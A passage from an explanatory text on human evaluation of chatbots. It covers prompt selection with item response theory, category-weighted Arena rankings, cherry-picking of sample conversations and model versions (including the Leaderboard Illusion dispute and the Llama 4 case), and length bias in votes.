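The gap between chatbots and people also varied by prompt set. One of the weaker chatbots lost to human replies by 70% to 10% on the hand-written questions and by 55% to 17% on the learners' conversations. It lost by only 42% to 40% on film dialogue and 35% to 33% on Twitter. Raters preferred DialoGPT's replies to the real Twitter replies by 41% to 32%.

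The human replies may explain part of this gap. People wrote answers to the hand-written questions for the evaluation, whereas the Twitter replies came from the original conversations and could refer to things the raters couldn't see. Still, if raters can hardly tell a weak chatbot from a person on a set of prompts, those prompts are unlikely to reveal a difference between two good chatbots.

### Prompts that reveal little

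Lee and colleagues found the weak prompts by calculating item-total correlations, which test designers use to spot bad exam questions. Each correlation measures how closely the result on one prompt follows the result on the whole set.

Suppose that researchers compare three pairs of models. Over all the other prompts, the second model leads by 100 votes in the first pair, leads by 20 in the second and trails by 80 in the third. On one prompt, with three raters, its margins are +3, +1 and −3. These follow the totals closely, with a correlation of 0.99. On another prompt, the margins are −1, +2 and 0. The correlation is −0.27, so that prompt is a poor guide to which model raters prefer overall. A real study needs many more than three pairs, because a correlation from so few can easily be due to chance.

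Many of the prompts that Lee and colleagues had drawn at random from Twitter and film dialogue scored low. An example in Sedoc and Ungar's *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2020) suggests why. The Twitter prompt "Not really" is hard to answer sensibly without knowing what came before. Other prompts allow almost any reply, such as an exchange in which one speaker asks whether something was useful, the other says yes and the first says "Ok". In either case the raters have little reason to prefer one reply, so their votes are mostly noise.

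A prompt can also correlate poorly with the total because it tests a different skill from most of the set. If a set has 190 casual remarks and ten arithmetic questions, and the models with the best small talk are bad at arithmetic, the ten questions will correlate poorly with the total however well they measure arithmetic. Deleting them would make the set more consistent but hide those models' weakness in arithmetic, so researchers should read the prompts with low correlations before removing any.

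### Item response theory

An item-total correlation also ignores how good the models are. A question that nearly everyone gets right can't separate two excellent students, but it may separate two weak ones. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the quality of the questions and the ability of the students together. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, showed how to use it to evaluate language software. In a common version, the probability that a student answers a question correctly is

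P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

Suppose two students have abilities of 0.5 and −0.5, and a question has a difficulty of 0. If the question's discrimination is 2, their chances of answering correctly are 73% and 27%, so it separates them well. If its discrimination is 0.2, their chances are about 52% and 48%, so it barely separates them. High discrimination doesn't help if the difficulty is too far from the students' abilities. With a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 3, both students fail more than 99% of the time.

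Sedoc and Ungar apply the method to side-by-side comparisons by treating each pair of models as one student and each prompt as an exam question. The ability θ is then how much better model B is than model A. Three raters vote on each prompt, and the score is B's votes minus A's, from −3 to 3. The probability of a score of at least c on prompt j is

P(score ≥ c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ − b_jc)))

where b_jc is the lead in quality that gives B an even chance of scoring c or more. With a single vote, and with a = 1 and b = 0 for every prompt, this is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The Bradley–Terry model therefore treats every prompt as equally informative, and item response theory drops that assumption.

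### Choosing prompts to save raters' time

Sedoc and Ungar used these estimates to shorten the set of 200 hand-written prompts. They first looked for near-duplicates. For example, one prompt says the user's name is David and then asks for the user's name, and another does the same with John. Most models treat the two alike, so the second adds little. They found six redundant prompts, whose votes correlated above 0.6 with the votes on another prompt.

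The researchers then took 20 comparisons between models, estimated each prompt's discrimination from 19 of them and tested the most discriminating prompts on the twentieth. Otherwise, a prompt that had separated the twentieth pair of models by luck would have looked informative. The standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimated difference between two models) was the same with the best 100 prompts as with all 200, but significantly higher with 100 random prompts. On the film dialogue, they could cut 1,000 prompts to 150 with a negligible loss of accuracy.

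Using fewer prompts saved little money. According to the study's *Appendix for Item Response Theory for Human Efficient Evaluation of Chatbots* (2020), three raters on 200 prompts cost $7.20. Halving the prompts would save $3.60 per pair of models, or $162 for all 45 pairs of ten models. Those raters spent only about six seconds on each choice. Judging the long answers that current models often write takes far more time, so a similar cut would probably save more today.

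The prompts that best separated the chatbots were usually not the hardest, and the best choice depended on the models. Sedoc and Ungar divided the chatbots into a stronger and a weaker group and chose prompts for each, which reduced the error more than using the same prompts for all of them. They suggest that asking for a name the user has just given is too easy to separate two nearly human chatbots, but that asking about the purpose of being intelligent might separate them. A prompt set can therefore become less useful as models improve, and the researchers recommend updating the estimates after every comparison.

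Sedoc and Ungar's results also raise doubts about reusing the 200 questions at all. Vinyals and Le's own network scored slightly higher on them than BlenderBot and DialoGPT, although neither difference was significant. No other network of the same general type matched its score. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that such networks may be hard to train well, or that this one may fit the questions unusually closely. They add that single-turn prompts may be unfair to BlenderBot, which Facebook designed for longer conversations.

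Item response theory needs votes from earlier comparisons on the same prompts. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, avoid the need for these votes by looking only at the replies of the two models under test. If the replies are very different, a tie is less likely. In one of their examples, the models must write a sentence using the words "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One writes about a man sitting at a table in a kitchen, and the other writes about the kitchen sitting at the table, so the choice is easy. On other prompts both sentences are fine, and the rater spends time on a comparison that ends in a tie.

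To measure the difference automatically, the researchers used the probability that each model had assigned to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its own reply. They scaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and calculated the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p_A(i) × log(p_A(i) / p_B(i))

where p_A(i) and p_B(i) are the scaled probabilities of the i-th token in each reply. The result is zero if the two sequences of probabilities are identical. This compares how confident the models were at each position and not what they wrote, so it is only a rough stand-in for a difference in quality. Raters then started with the prompts that had the highest scores. The rule is fixed before anyone votes, which distinguishes it from picking prompts after seeing the results.

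The reduction in ties varied widely between pairs of models. For two sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model, the top fifth of the prompts produced 54.6% fewer ties than a random selection. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the reduction was 22.4%. When Boubdir and colleagues compared Flan-T5 with Dolly, choosing prompts by KL divergence increased ties by 1.4%, while choosing them by a related measure reduced ties by 9.9%. They point out that models from different families tie less often anyway, so there are fewer ties to avoid.

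They also found that ratings settled sooner with their own ordering of the prompts. In both same-family comparisons, the wrong model was still ahead after 30% of the prompts in random order, whereas with their ordering the right model took the lead early and stayed ahead. For the two Dolly models, however, the final ratings were about 1,403 and 1,397, which corresponds to a win rate of only 51%, so it means little which of them was ahead.

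In a broader test on machine translation and summarisation, *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) compares several rules for choosing which texts people should judge. Most of the rules use automatic scores, which are easy enough to calculate for every text. The table shows how much data each rule needed to match the accuracy of random selection, so a lower figure is better.

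| Rule for choosing texts | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores rank the models as they do on the full set | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| The models' outputs differ most | 76.8% | 88.7% |
| Automatic scores vary most between models | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Automatic scores are lowest on average | 85.0% | 73.7% |
| Item response theory gives the highest difficulty × discrimination | 87.2% | 99.5% |

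The best rules saved almost 30%, much less than the half that Sedoc and Ungar saved. One likely reason is that Sedoc and Ungar could learn from human votes on the same prompts, while Zouhar and colleagues relied mostly on automatic scores. Item response theory saved 13% on translation and almost nothing on summaries. The quality of the automatic scores also mattered. With word-overlap scores such as BLEU, selection was no better than random, or even worse. Automatic scores are less reliable for conversation than for translation, so these savings may not carry over to chatbots.

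Organisers of a public test may have to choose the texts before they know which models will enter. Zouhar and colleagues trained software to predict a text's usefulness from the text alone. Choosing texts on which it predicted that models' outputs would differ required, for translation, about 21% less data than random selection, while choosing the texts it predicted to be hardest required 7% more.

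Choosing texts on which some existing models do badly can also put those models at an unfair disadvantage when researchers compare them with new ones. Zouhar and colleagues therefore advise against selecting texts by average score. They also found that people tended to take longer to judge the texts that were hard for the models, so using fewer but harder texts may not reduce evaluation time proportionally.

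### Correcting the mix

Choosing prompts to avoid ties makes the conflict between the two aims worse. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour some kinds of challenge and neglect areas where models behave alike. They intend it for deciding which prompts to judge first on a limited budget, not for excluding the rest. A set of prompts chosen to avoid ties can't show how often two versions of a model are equally good, which a developer needs to know to tell whether users will notice an upgrade.

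The usual remedy is to weight the results. Researchers divide the prompts into categories, calculate a win rate for each and combine these according to the share of each category in the intended use:

overall win rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

where p is the win rate in a category, w is that category's share and the shares add up to 1. This is the calculation that gave model A 55% and 46%. Researchers can therefore collect one set of votes and report results for several uses.

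Weighting has a cost in precision. If each prompt gets one independent vote, the standard error of the weighted win rate is

√(Σ w_k² × p_k(1 − p_k) / n_k)

where n_k is the number of prompts in category k. With 100 advice prompts and 100 factual questions, the 95% margin of error for model A is about ±6.6 percentage points on the even mix. On the mix with 80% factual questions it is ±7.9 points, because most of the estimate now rests on half of the votes. A set of 40 advice prompts and 160 factual questions would bring it back to about ±6.7. It is better to sample roughly the right mix from the start and leave small corrections to the weights.

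Weighting by topic also can't correct for selection within a topic. If researchers keep only the factual questions on which the two models disagree, giving factual questions more weight won't bring back those on which the models agreed. Zouhar and colleagues chose equal numbers of texts from areas such as news and social media, and most of their selection rules still beat random selection. Choosing equal numbers keeps every area in the set, but the texts within each area may still be unusual.

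A better fix is to also judge a random sample of the less informative prompts, where the two models' replies are similar. Suppose that two models give clearly different replies to 60 of 200 prompts, and that raters prefer model A on 40 of these and model B on 20. On those prompts alone, A wins two thirds of the time, with no ties. The researchers then draw 14 of the other 140 prompts at random, and raters call 12 ties and give each model one win. Each of the 14 stands for ten prompts, so the estimate for the full set is 50 wins for A, 30 for B and 120 ties. Raters have judged 74 prompts instead of 200, and the result now shows that the models usually tie. The estimate of 120 ties is rough because it is based on only 14 prompts.

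All of this assumes the researchers know what mix of prompts they want to represent. Often they don't, or the model has many groups of users who want different things.

### Rankings by category on public arenas

Public arenas only partly solve the problem, because the real users who write the prompts are just the people who visit the site. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They used software to group the prompts by topic and corrected the groups by hand. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, probably a far larger share than in the general public's use of chatbots.

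The collection also contained prompts that few researchers would choose. More than 1,000 were just greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases even though the replies often differed very little. Another 205 were versions of a well-known chatbot test, counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Users sent many of these prompts to test a model, not because they needed an answer.

The French government's compar:IA attracts different users. Termignon and colleagues report that about 89% of its prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% in a large, older collection of Arena conversations. Science and technology make up 18% of its prompts and education another 14%, perhaps because schools use the site heavily. A national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026, which could further increase the share of prompts about schoolwork. Termignon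 and colleagues warn that the leaderboard depends on the prompts and on who chooses to take part, and call its rankings indicative.

The ranking of models changes more for some categories of prompt than for others. Jung and colleagues compared the ranking in each of 53 categories with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for server administration, home maintenance and applied engineering, but only 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for building web pages, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models from Anthropic was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

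MiniMax-M1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. Checking 53 models in 53 categories takes about 2,800 significance tests, and around 140 would pass at the 5% level by chance alone. But the gap between MiniMax-M1's win rate in mathematics and its win rate elsewhere was more than eight standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

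Other category results are less certain. Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell 16 places on prompts about political and historical disputes, but Jung and colleagues note that it had few votes there. Small categories produce noisier rankings, and noise alone lowers the correlation with the overall ranking. Many positions are uncertain even in the full collection. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), which uses the same release of Arena data, finds that the model in second place could plausibly be anywhere from second to seventh.

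Topic is only one way to divide prompts. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that a rating can change with features of the prompt, such as its length. In the simplest case, each model's rating is a straight line:

rating = starting value + slope × prompt length

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the length of the prompts. Suppose that model A leads model B by 60 rating points minus 0.2 points for every token in the prompt. At 100 tokens, A leads by 40 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. At 300 tokens they are level, and at 500 tokens A trails by 40 points and wins 44% of comparisons.

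Avelar Menendez and colleagues found such reversals among five older models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, in about 55,000 Arena votes. But the uncertainty grew with prompt length, and several of the models could not be ranked reliably on long prompts. The ratings may also not change linearly with prompt length, so a crossing at a length with few votes is weak evidence that the better model has changed.

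The language of the prompts can matter as much as their topic. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) moved some models up by as many as 15 places in the ranking by adding votes on prompts in a single favourable language. The added votes equalled about a tenth of an Arena dataset.

Jung and colleagues propose letting readers set the mix of prompts. In their interface, a user selects categories, reads example prompts, assigns weights and sees the ranking change. They tried it with ten practitioners, who used it to look beyond the overall ranking and compare models for their own needs. The test was small and examined whether people find the tool useful, so it doesn't establish that they choose better models with it.

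The reliability of the calculation depends on how the prompts are categorized. Jung and colleagues put each prompt into one topic group, but the category tags in Arena's own data often overlap, as *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* points out. If a prompt is tagged as both coding and mathematics, a user who gives weight to both categories counts each vote on it twice. A model's leads in both categories may also come from many of the same prompts.

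## Cherry-picked conversations and model versions

Even with a fair set of prompts, researchers can make a model look better by choosing which of its replies, conversations or versions to report. Cherry-picking means making this choice after seeing the outputs, in a way that favours one result. A researcher who decides in advance to print the reply to every tenth prompt is not cherry-picking, even if those replies happen to be unusually good. The purpose of the choice also matters. Li and colleagues handpicked a pair of conversations to compare wordings of a question, but no chatbot's ranking depended on that choice.

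Choosing items by hand can be reasonable if it follows a rule fixed beforehand. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French, includes a datasheet that records how the researchers selected items for human evaluation. The options include a random draw, a random draw adjusted to keep the sample representative, and selection by hand, either without a specific criterion or for balance or variety. These options describe the method of selection but not its timing. A reader needs to know both, because someone can aim for variety before or after learning which items favour their own model.

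### Hard cases

Labeling an example "selected" discloses the cherry-picking but doesn't make the example more typical. The example can support a claim that the model is able to write such a reply, but not that it usually does.

Rare failures have to be searched for, and one example is enough to show that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, even if finding it took thousands of attempts. The search becomes misleading when researchers present the failure as typical or search one model harder than another. Suppose two models each fail once in 1,000 replies on average. Researchers who check 3,000 replies from one model have a 95% chance of finding a failure, but if they check only 100 from the other, the chance is about 10%. Researchers should therefore report how many replies they checked from each model.

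Researchers can legitimately drop a bad transcript because of a technical fault if they apply the same rule to both models. Suppose two equally good models each produce 100 transcripts, of which 30 are bad. The researchers look through the new model's bad transcripts, find six with a lost message and remove them. The new model now has 24 bad transcripts out of 94, or 26%, against 30% for the old one. All six faults may have been real, but the researchers never looked for the same faults in the old model's transcripts. It would be safer if every transcript were checked by someone who can't see the models' names or the votes. A transcript should stay in if the model caused the fault, for example by taking too long to reply, because users would have the same problem.

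Some competitions have used automatic scores to decide which chatbots people would judge. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) cite ConvAI2, the 2018 competition in which Hugging Face's entry had the best automatic scores, and the sixth Dialog System Technology Challenge. This isn't cherry-picking if the organisers choose the score before seeing which entries it would keep. But automatic scores can disagree with human judgement, as they did for Hugging Face's entry, so the filter may remove the chatbot that people would have liked best.

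ConvAI2's organisers also discarded the results of their live evaluation, because many of the conversations were senseless or offensive or ignored the instructions. They decided this after seeing the data, but the problem affected the whole evaluation and they reported it. The decision helped an entrant only if the discarded results would have lowered its ranking.

### The best of several replies

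Suppose that 30% of a model's replies to a prompt are good. If a researcher generates five independent replies and shows only the best, the chance that it is good is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

because the best reply is bad only if all five are. A reader who doesn't know about the other four would think the model much better than it is. With ten replies the figure is 97%. Even a model that writes a good reply only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 attempts.

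The effect on a side-by-side comparison is just as large. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and a researcher shows raters the best of four replies from A next to a single reply from B. Each of the five replies is equally likely to be the best, so A wins 80% of the time. This assumes there are no ties and the raters agree with the researcher about which reply is better.

Choosing among several replies is not cherry-picking if the chatbot does it for every user. Google's Meena, introduced in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), generated 20 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one it gave the highest probability. This would have been unfair only if the tested version had chosen from 20 candidates while the version for users sent the first reply it generated.

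In a longer conversation, choosing the best reply at each turn can improve the result much more than choosing the best whole conversation. If 30% of replies are good, independently of each other, the chance that all six replies in a conversation are good is 0.3^6, or about 0.07%. Generating 100 conversations raises the chance of getting at least one like this to only about 7%. But if a researcher generates five replies at every turn and continues with the best, each turn has an 83% chance of a good reply, and the chance that all six are good is 0.83^6, or about 33%. Readers therefore need to know which kind of selection produced a sample conversation.

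### Sample conversations in chatbot papers

The Meena paper calls its four sample conversations "cherry picked" and explains that the researchers chose them after they were complete and did not choose the replies within them. Two are excerpts from numbered conversations in a public collection, so readers can look up the full conversations. An appendix also includes randomly drawn conversations.

In one of the chosen conversations, Meena made a memorable joke. It told a user that a cow had gone to Harvard to study "bovine sciences", then added that horses go to "Hayvard". The researchers could not find the joke in their data. It is good evidence that Meena could produce wordplay over several turns, but little evidence of how often it did. BlenderBot's developers later asked their own chatbot about a pun on hay, Harvard and horses. It said once that it understood the pun, but its other answers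 made clear that it didn't. This doesn't show that Meena, a different model, would have failed too, but a reader learns more from follow-up questions like these than from the joke alone.

The BlenderBot paper, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), also labels its successful conversations "cherry-picked". It prints failures too, some selected from chats with paid workers and others that the researchers themselves provoked. But the most informative evidence is its count of phrases across the chat logs. BlenderBot used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, while people used it six times in the same number of messages. Someone reading one good conversation would probably see a polite question and not notice the repetition.

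The researchers also compared BlenderBot with Meena using Google's published conversations, and raters found BlenderBot more engaging in 75% of the comparisons. The researchers warn that Google had removed some toxic conversations before publication, which may have affected the result. If raters would have disliked those conversations, removing them helped Meena, and BlenderBot's true lead was larger. The BlenderBot team had also removed conversations, but only when software flagged something the human partner had written. That rule is safer than filtering by the chatbot's replies, but a bad reply can still provoke a rude answer that gets the conversation removed.

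*BlenderBot 3* (2022) has a section of "cherry and lemon picked" conversations, meaning good and bad examples. The good ones include chats about yoga and pet hamsters, and the bad ones include vague answers, factual mistakes and replies that got past the safety filter. The paper also reports that 0.16% of messages from the largest deployed version were flagged as rude or inappropriate. This figure lets readers see what the failures look like without overestimating how common they are.

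A paper can also put an example in context by printing the rating it received, as *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) does for its sample dialogues. One dialogue with the entry Lost in Conversation scored 4 out of 4. Another, in which Hugging Face's entry asks the user "what is your favorite rock? mine is rock", scored 2 out of 4. Readers can compare such scores with each chatbot's average to judge whether the example is typical.

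### The best of several model versions

A company that tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score gains an advantage in the same way. Suppose ten versions are equally good. Their measured ratings will still differ, because each contains a random error. If F(x) is the chance that one version's error is below x, the chance that all ten errors are below x is F(x)^10. This reaches 50% when F(x) is about 0.933, which for normally distributed errors means x is about 1.5 standard errors. The highest of the ten ratings therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high.

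If a model version plays evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well known, one rating point changes its expected win rate by about 0.144 percentage points. With 1,000 independent votes and no ties, the standard error of the win rate is 1.58 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. With 3,000 votes, it is about six rating points.

| Equally good versions tested | Best score above true level, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
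|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Model versions usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the best of ten should score about 34 points above the average version. On average, 20²/(20² + 10²), or 80%, of that lead is real. The other 20%, about seven points, is due to luck and should disappear in a new test.

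### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how companies used this strategy on Chatbot Arena. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete there. They collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. This method is approximate because models sometimes give wrong or inconsistent answers about their origin.

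The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google over three months. Another 16 from Meta appeared on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Companies could withdraw private versions without publishing their scores. The researchers never saw those scores, so they could show that Meta had many chances to select a good result, but not how much it gained.

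To estimate the gain, they simulated the process and ran a small experiment on the real site. The simulated gain is hard to rely on because the paper reports it inconsistently. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

Cohere submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. Luck alone can therefore move a model past several competitors, but one pair is too few to measure the average advantage. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is just over two standard errors, so it may partly reflect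 a real difference between the versions.

The researchers add that a company that tests many versions and publishes the best can outrank a competitor that has better models on average but submits only one. They found no private versions from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew they could submit several.

### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators, then called LMArena, dispute both the size of the advantage and the claim of favouritism. They estimate that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points through luck. This is plausible, since the simple calculation above gives 14 points for the same case. But at Arena's current minimum of 1,000 votes, the same calculation gives about 25 points.

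A technical note from the operators, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation doesn't separate finding a version that really is better from finding one that got lucky. The operators see nothing wrong with the first, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. The distinction is correct, so much of a selected version's lead may be genuine. But it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness. If only some companies know they may test 27 versions, the others lose the chance to find their best one.

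LMArena says that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, within the site's capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy was not entirely clear.

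The operators also argue that the effect of luck fades as new votes come in. It does, but more slowly if the old votes still count. Suppose a version's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. If the site adds 2,000 new votes and keeps the old ones, the expected error falls to 11 × 3,000/5,000, or about seven points. If it calculates the score from the new votes alone, the expected error falls to zero at once, but the margin of error is larger. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a recalculation of this kind in July 2026, when the site updated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards to count only votes from 1 July onwards. The entry doesn't give a reason.

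### The Llama 4 case

New votes don't help if a company reports the score of a different version from the one it releases. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it praised its Maverick model's performance relative to its cost, and in the same sentence cited a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That version took second place on the leaderboard, but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different one. Meta said in fine print that it had optimised the tested version "for conversationality", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

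Within days, LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a social media post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

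In Meta's defence, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name on the site included "Experimental". The score of 1,417 may have accurately measured how much voters liked that version, but most people reading the announcement would have taken it as evidence about the model they could download. A drop of about 30 places is probably too large to be luck, which suggests that the customisation itself appealed to voters.

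Arena has since tightened its rules. A company that wants a score before a model's public release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. It also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release, although the policy gives no number. Arena's April 2026 rules let a company choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) when Arena added the company's public model to the site, but the current rules don't cover this.

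Companies may still test several private versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any version. They can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun, so they can hide a bad score only before release. Arena also has a growing business to protect. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This commercial interest makes outside checks on the leaderboard more important, though it isn't evidence of favouritism.

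### Remedies and their gaps

The simplest way to avoid cherry-picking sample conversations is to draw them at random, as the Meena paper did in its appendix. A random draw gives a fair picture of typical quality if researchers make it only once. Redrawing until they like the sample is also cherry-picking, so they should announce the random seed beforehand. Small random samples are also likely to miss rare errors. If 1% of conversations contain a serious error, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none. Researchers can fill this gap by adding selected failures, with an estimate of how often such failures happen.

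Publishing every output lets others search for faults and count habits such as BlenderBot's repeated questions. But outsiders can't tell whether the researchers ran the study twice and published the better run. Researchers may also have to remove private or toxic messages, and readers can't check what is missing. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena's operators left private contests out of the data they released, so anyone relying on those data would have seen the winning versions but not the ones that companies had tested and dropped.

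Researchers can limit their own freedom by pre-registering a study, which means publishing a plan before they collect votes. The plan lists the prompts, the model versions, the number of raters, the reasons for excluding data and the calculation that will decide the winner. It would also settle, for example, whether the first turn of a conversation counts, a choice that mattered in Smith and colleagues' comparison of BlenderBot with its smaller version. A pre-registered plan can still be unfair, because a developer can try many prompt sets privately and then register the one on which its model did best. The plan is also of little use unless someone compares it with the final report.

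A strict plan can also keep researchers from following up something unexpected in the data. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a way to explore without treating chance patterns as discoveries. In its example, a model answers 102 of 160 questions correctly, and the researchers want to know which kinds of question cause the errors. They search for patterns in one part of the data and check them in a second part they held back. They also shuffle the question-type labels to see how large a difference can arise by chance. They report a pattern only if the model also does worse on the same group of questions in the second part, by at least an amount they set beforehand.

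A company can also use one set of votes to choose a model version and a fresh set to score it. The luck that helped the version win the first round doesn't carry over to the second, however many versions the company tried. This no longer works if the company dislikes the second score, changes the model and tests it again on the same prompts, because it is then selecting on the second set as well.

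For public leaderboards, *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing the score of every version tested, with no option to withdraw it, and limiting each company to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. Publishing even just the number of versions would help readers estimate how much of the best score is luck. Neither rule would stop a company from hiring its own raters and testing 50 versions before it submits one. Such testing would preserve the advantage of companies that can afford it, but it wouldn't inflate the public score by luck, because new voters would judge the chosen version.

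A complete list of tested versions also can't prove that the company released the version it names. If a model's weights are downloadable, outsiders can run the released files and compare the results. When a model runs only on the company's servers, outsiders have to rely on the company's written promise and watch for changes in the replies.

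## Length, formatting and order effects

Voters ranked a version of Llama 4 that Meta had optimised "for conversationality" far above the version that developers could download. Votes can depend on a reply's presentation as well as its content. Presentation bias occurs when a feature such as length, bold text or screen position changes votes without making the reply better for the user. A preference for whichever reply is on the left is a clear case, because a reply's position doesn't affect its content.

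A preference for longer replies is harder to classify as a bias. Suppose a user asks how to unblock a sink, and raters prefer a 300-word reply to a 100-word one. They may like its warning about mixing cleaning products, or they may just be impressed by its length. Only the second reason would be a bias, and we can't tell from the vote alone which reason they had.

Collecting more votes doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Suppose the longer reply wins 70 of 100 comparisons. It wins 48 of the 60 in which it includes a useful step that the shorter reply leaves out, and 22 of the 40 in which the extra words are padding. Longer replies therefore win 70% of the time overall, but padded replies win only 55%, where 50% would mean no effect. To measure the bias directly, researchers have to change the presentation and keep the content the same. Most published figures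 come from replies that differed in both, so they show an association and not a cause.

### How often the longer reply wins

Longer answers can win much more often than shorter ones. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and asked people at a conference and online to compare the results. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes on answers that differed in length. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, so hurried clicking is unlikely to explain the pattern.

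But some of the short answers were probably worse. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a median of 61 tokens and came last. Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. The median for DeepSeek's chatbot rose to 508 tokens, and its deficit against a reference model from NVIDIA shrank from 207 rating points to 35. Both deficits are statistically corrected for length and formatting, which suggests that the longer answers were also better. Chatbots could also do well without writing longer answers. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference, and another gained 98 points with almost no change in length.

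Other data show only a modest difference in length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 169,000 pairs of replies with a human preference for each. The preferred reply was longer by an average of 16 characters, or about three words. Giving a program the length of each reply raised the share of preferences it predicted correctly from 72% to 75%, and a toxicity score raised it to 78%.

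This is consistent with the 72% in the previous study. In most HH-RLHF pairs, the two replies were nearly equal in length, so raters rarely had the chance to choose a much longer one. Study design can matter too. Smith and colleagues, for example, found a strong preference for longer replies mainly in side-by-side comparisons.

### Making the weaker answer longer

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested the role of length by reversing which answer was longer. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers compared the answers and chose the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. However, the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who ignored the content and always picked the longer answer would have chosen the higher-level one almost every time.

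For the follow-up, the researchers kept the best answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones, aiming to make each longer than the best answer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the best answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target was 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 judgements on pairs they had judged before, with the weaker answer replaced by its longer version. The best answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 11 to 41 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it.

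Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original advantage went with length. They assumed that length had helped the best answer by L percentage points before the change and hurt it by the same amount afterwards, while its other merits, Q, stayed the same:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

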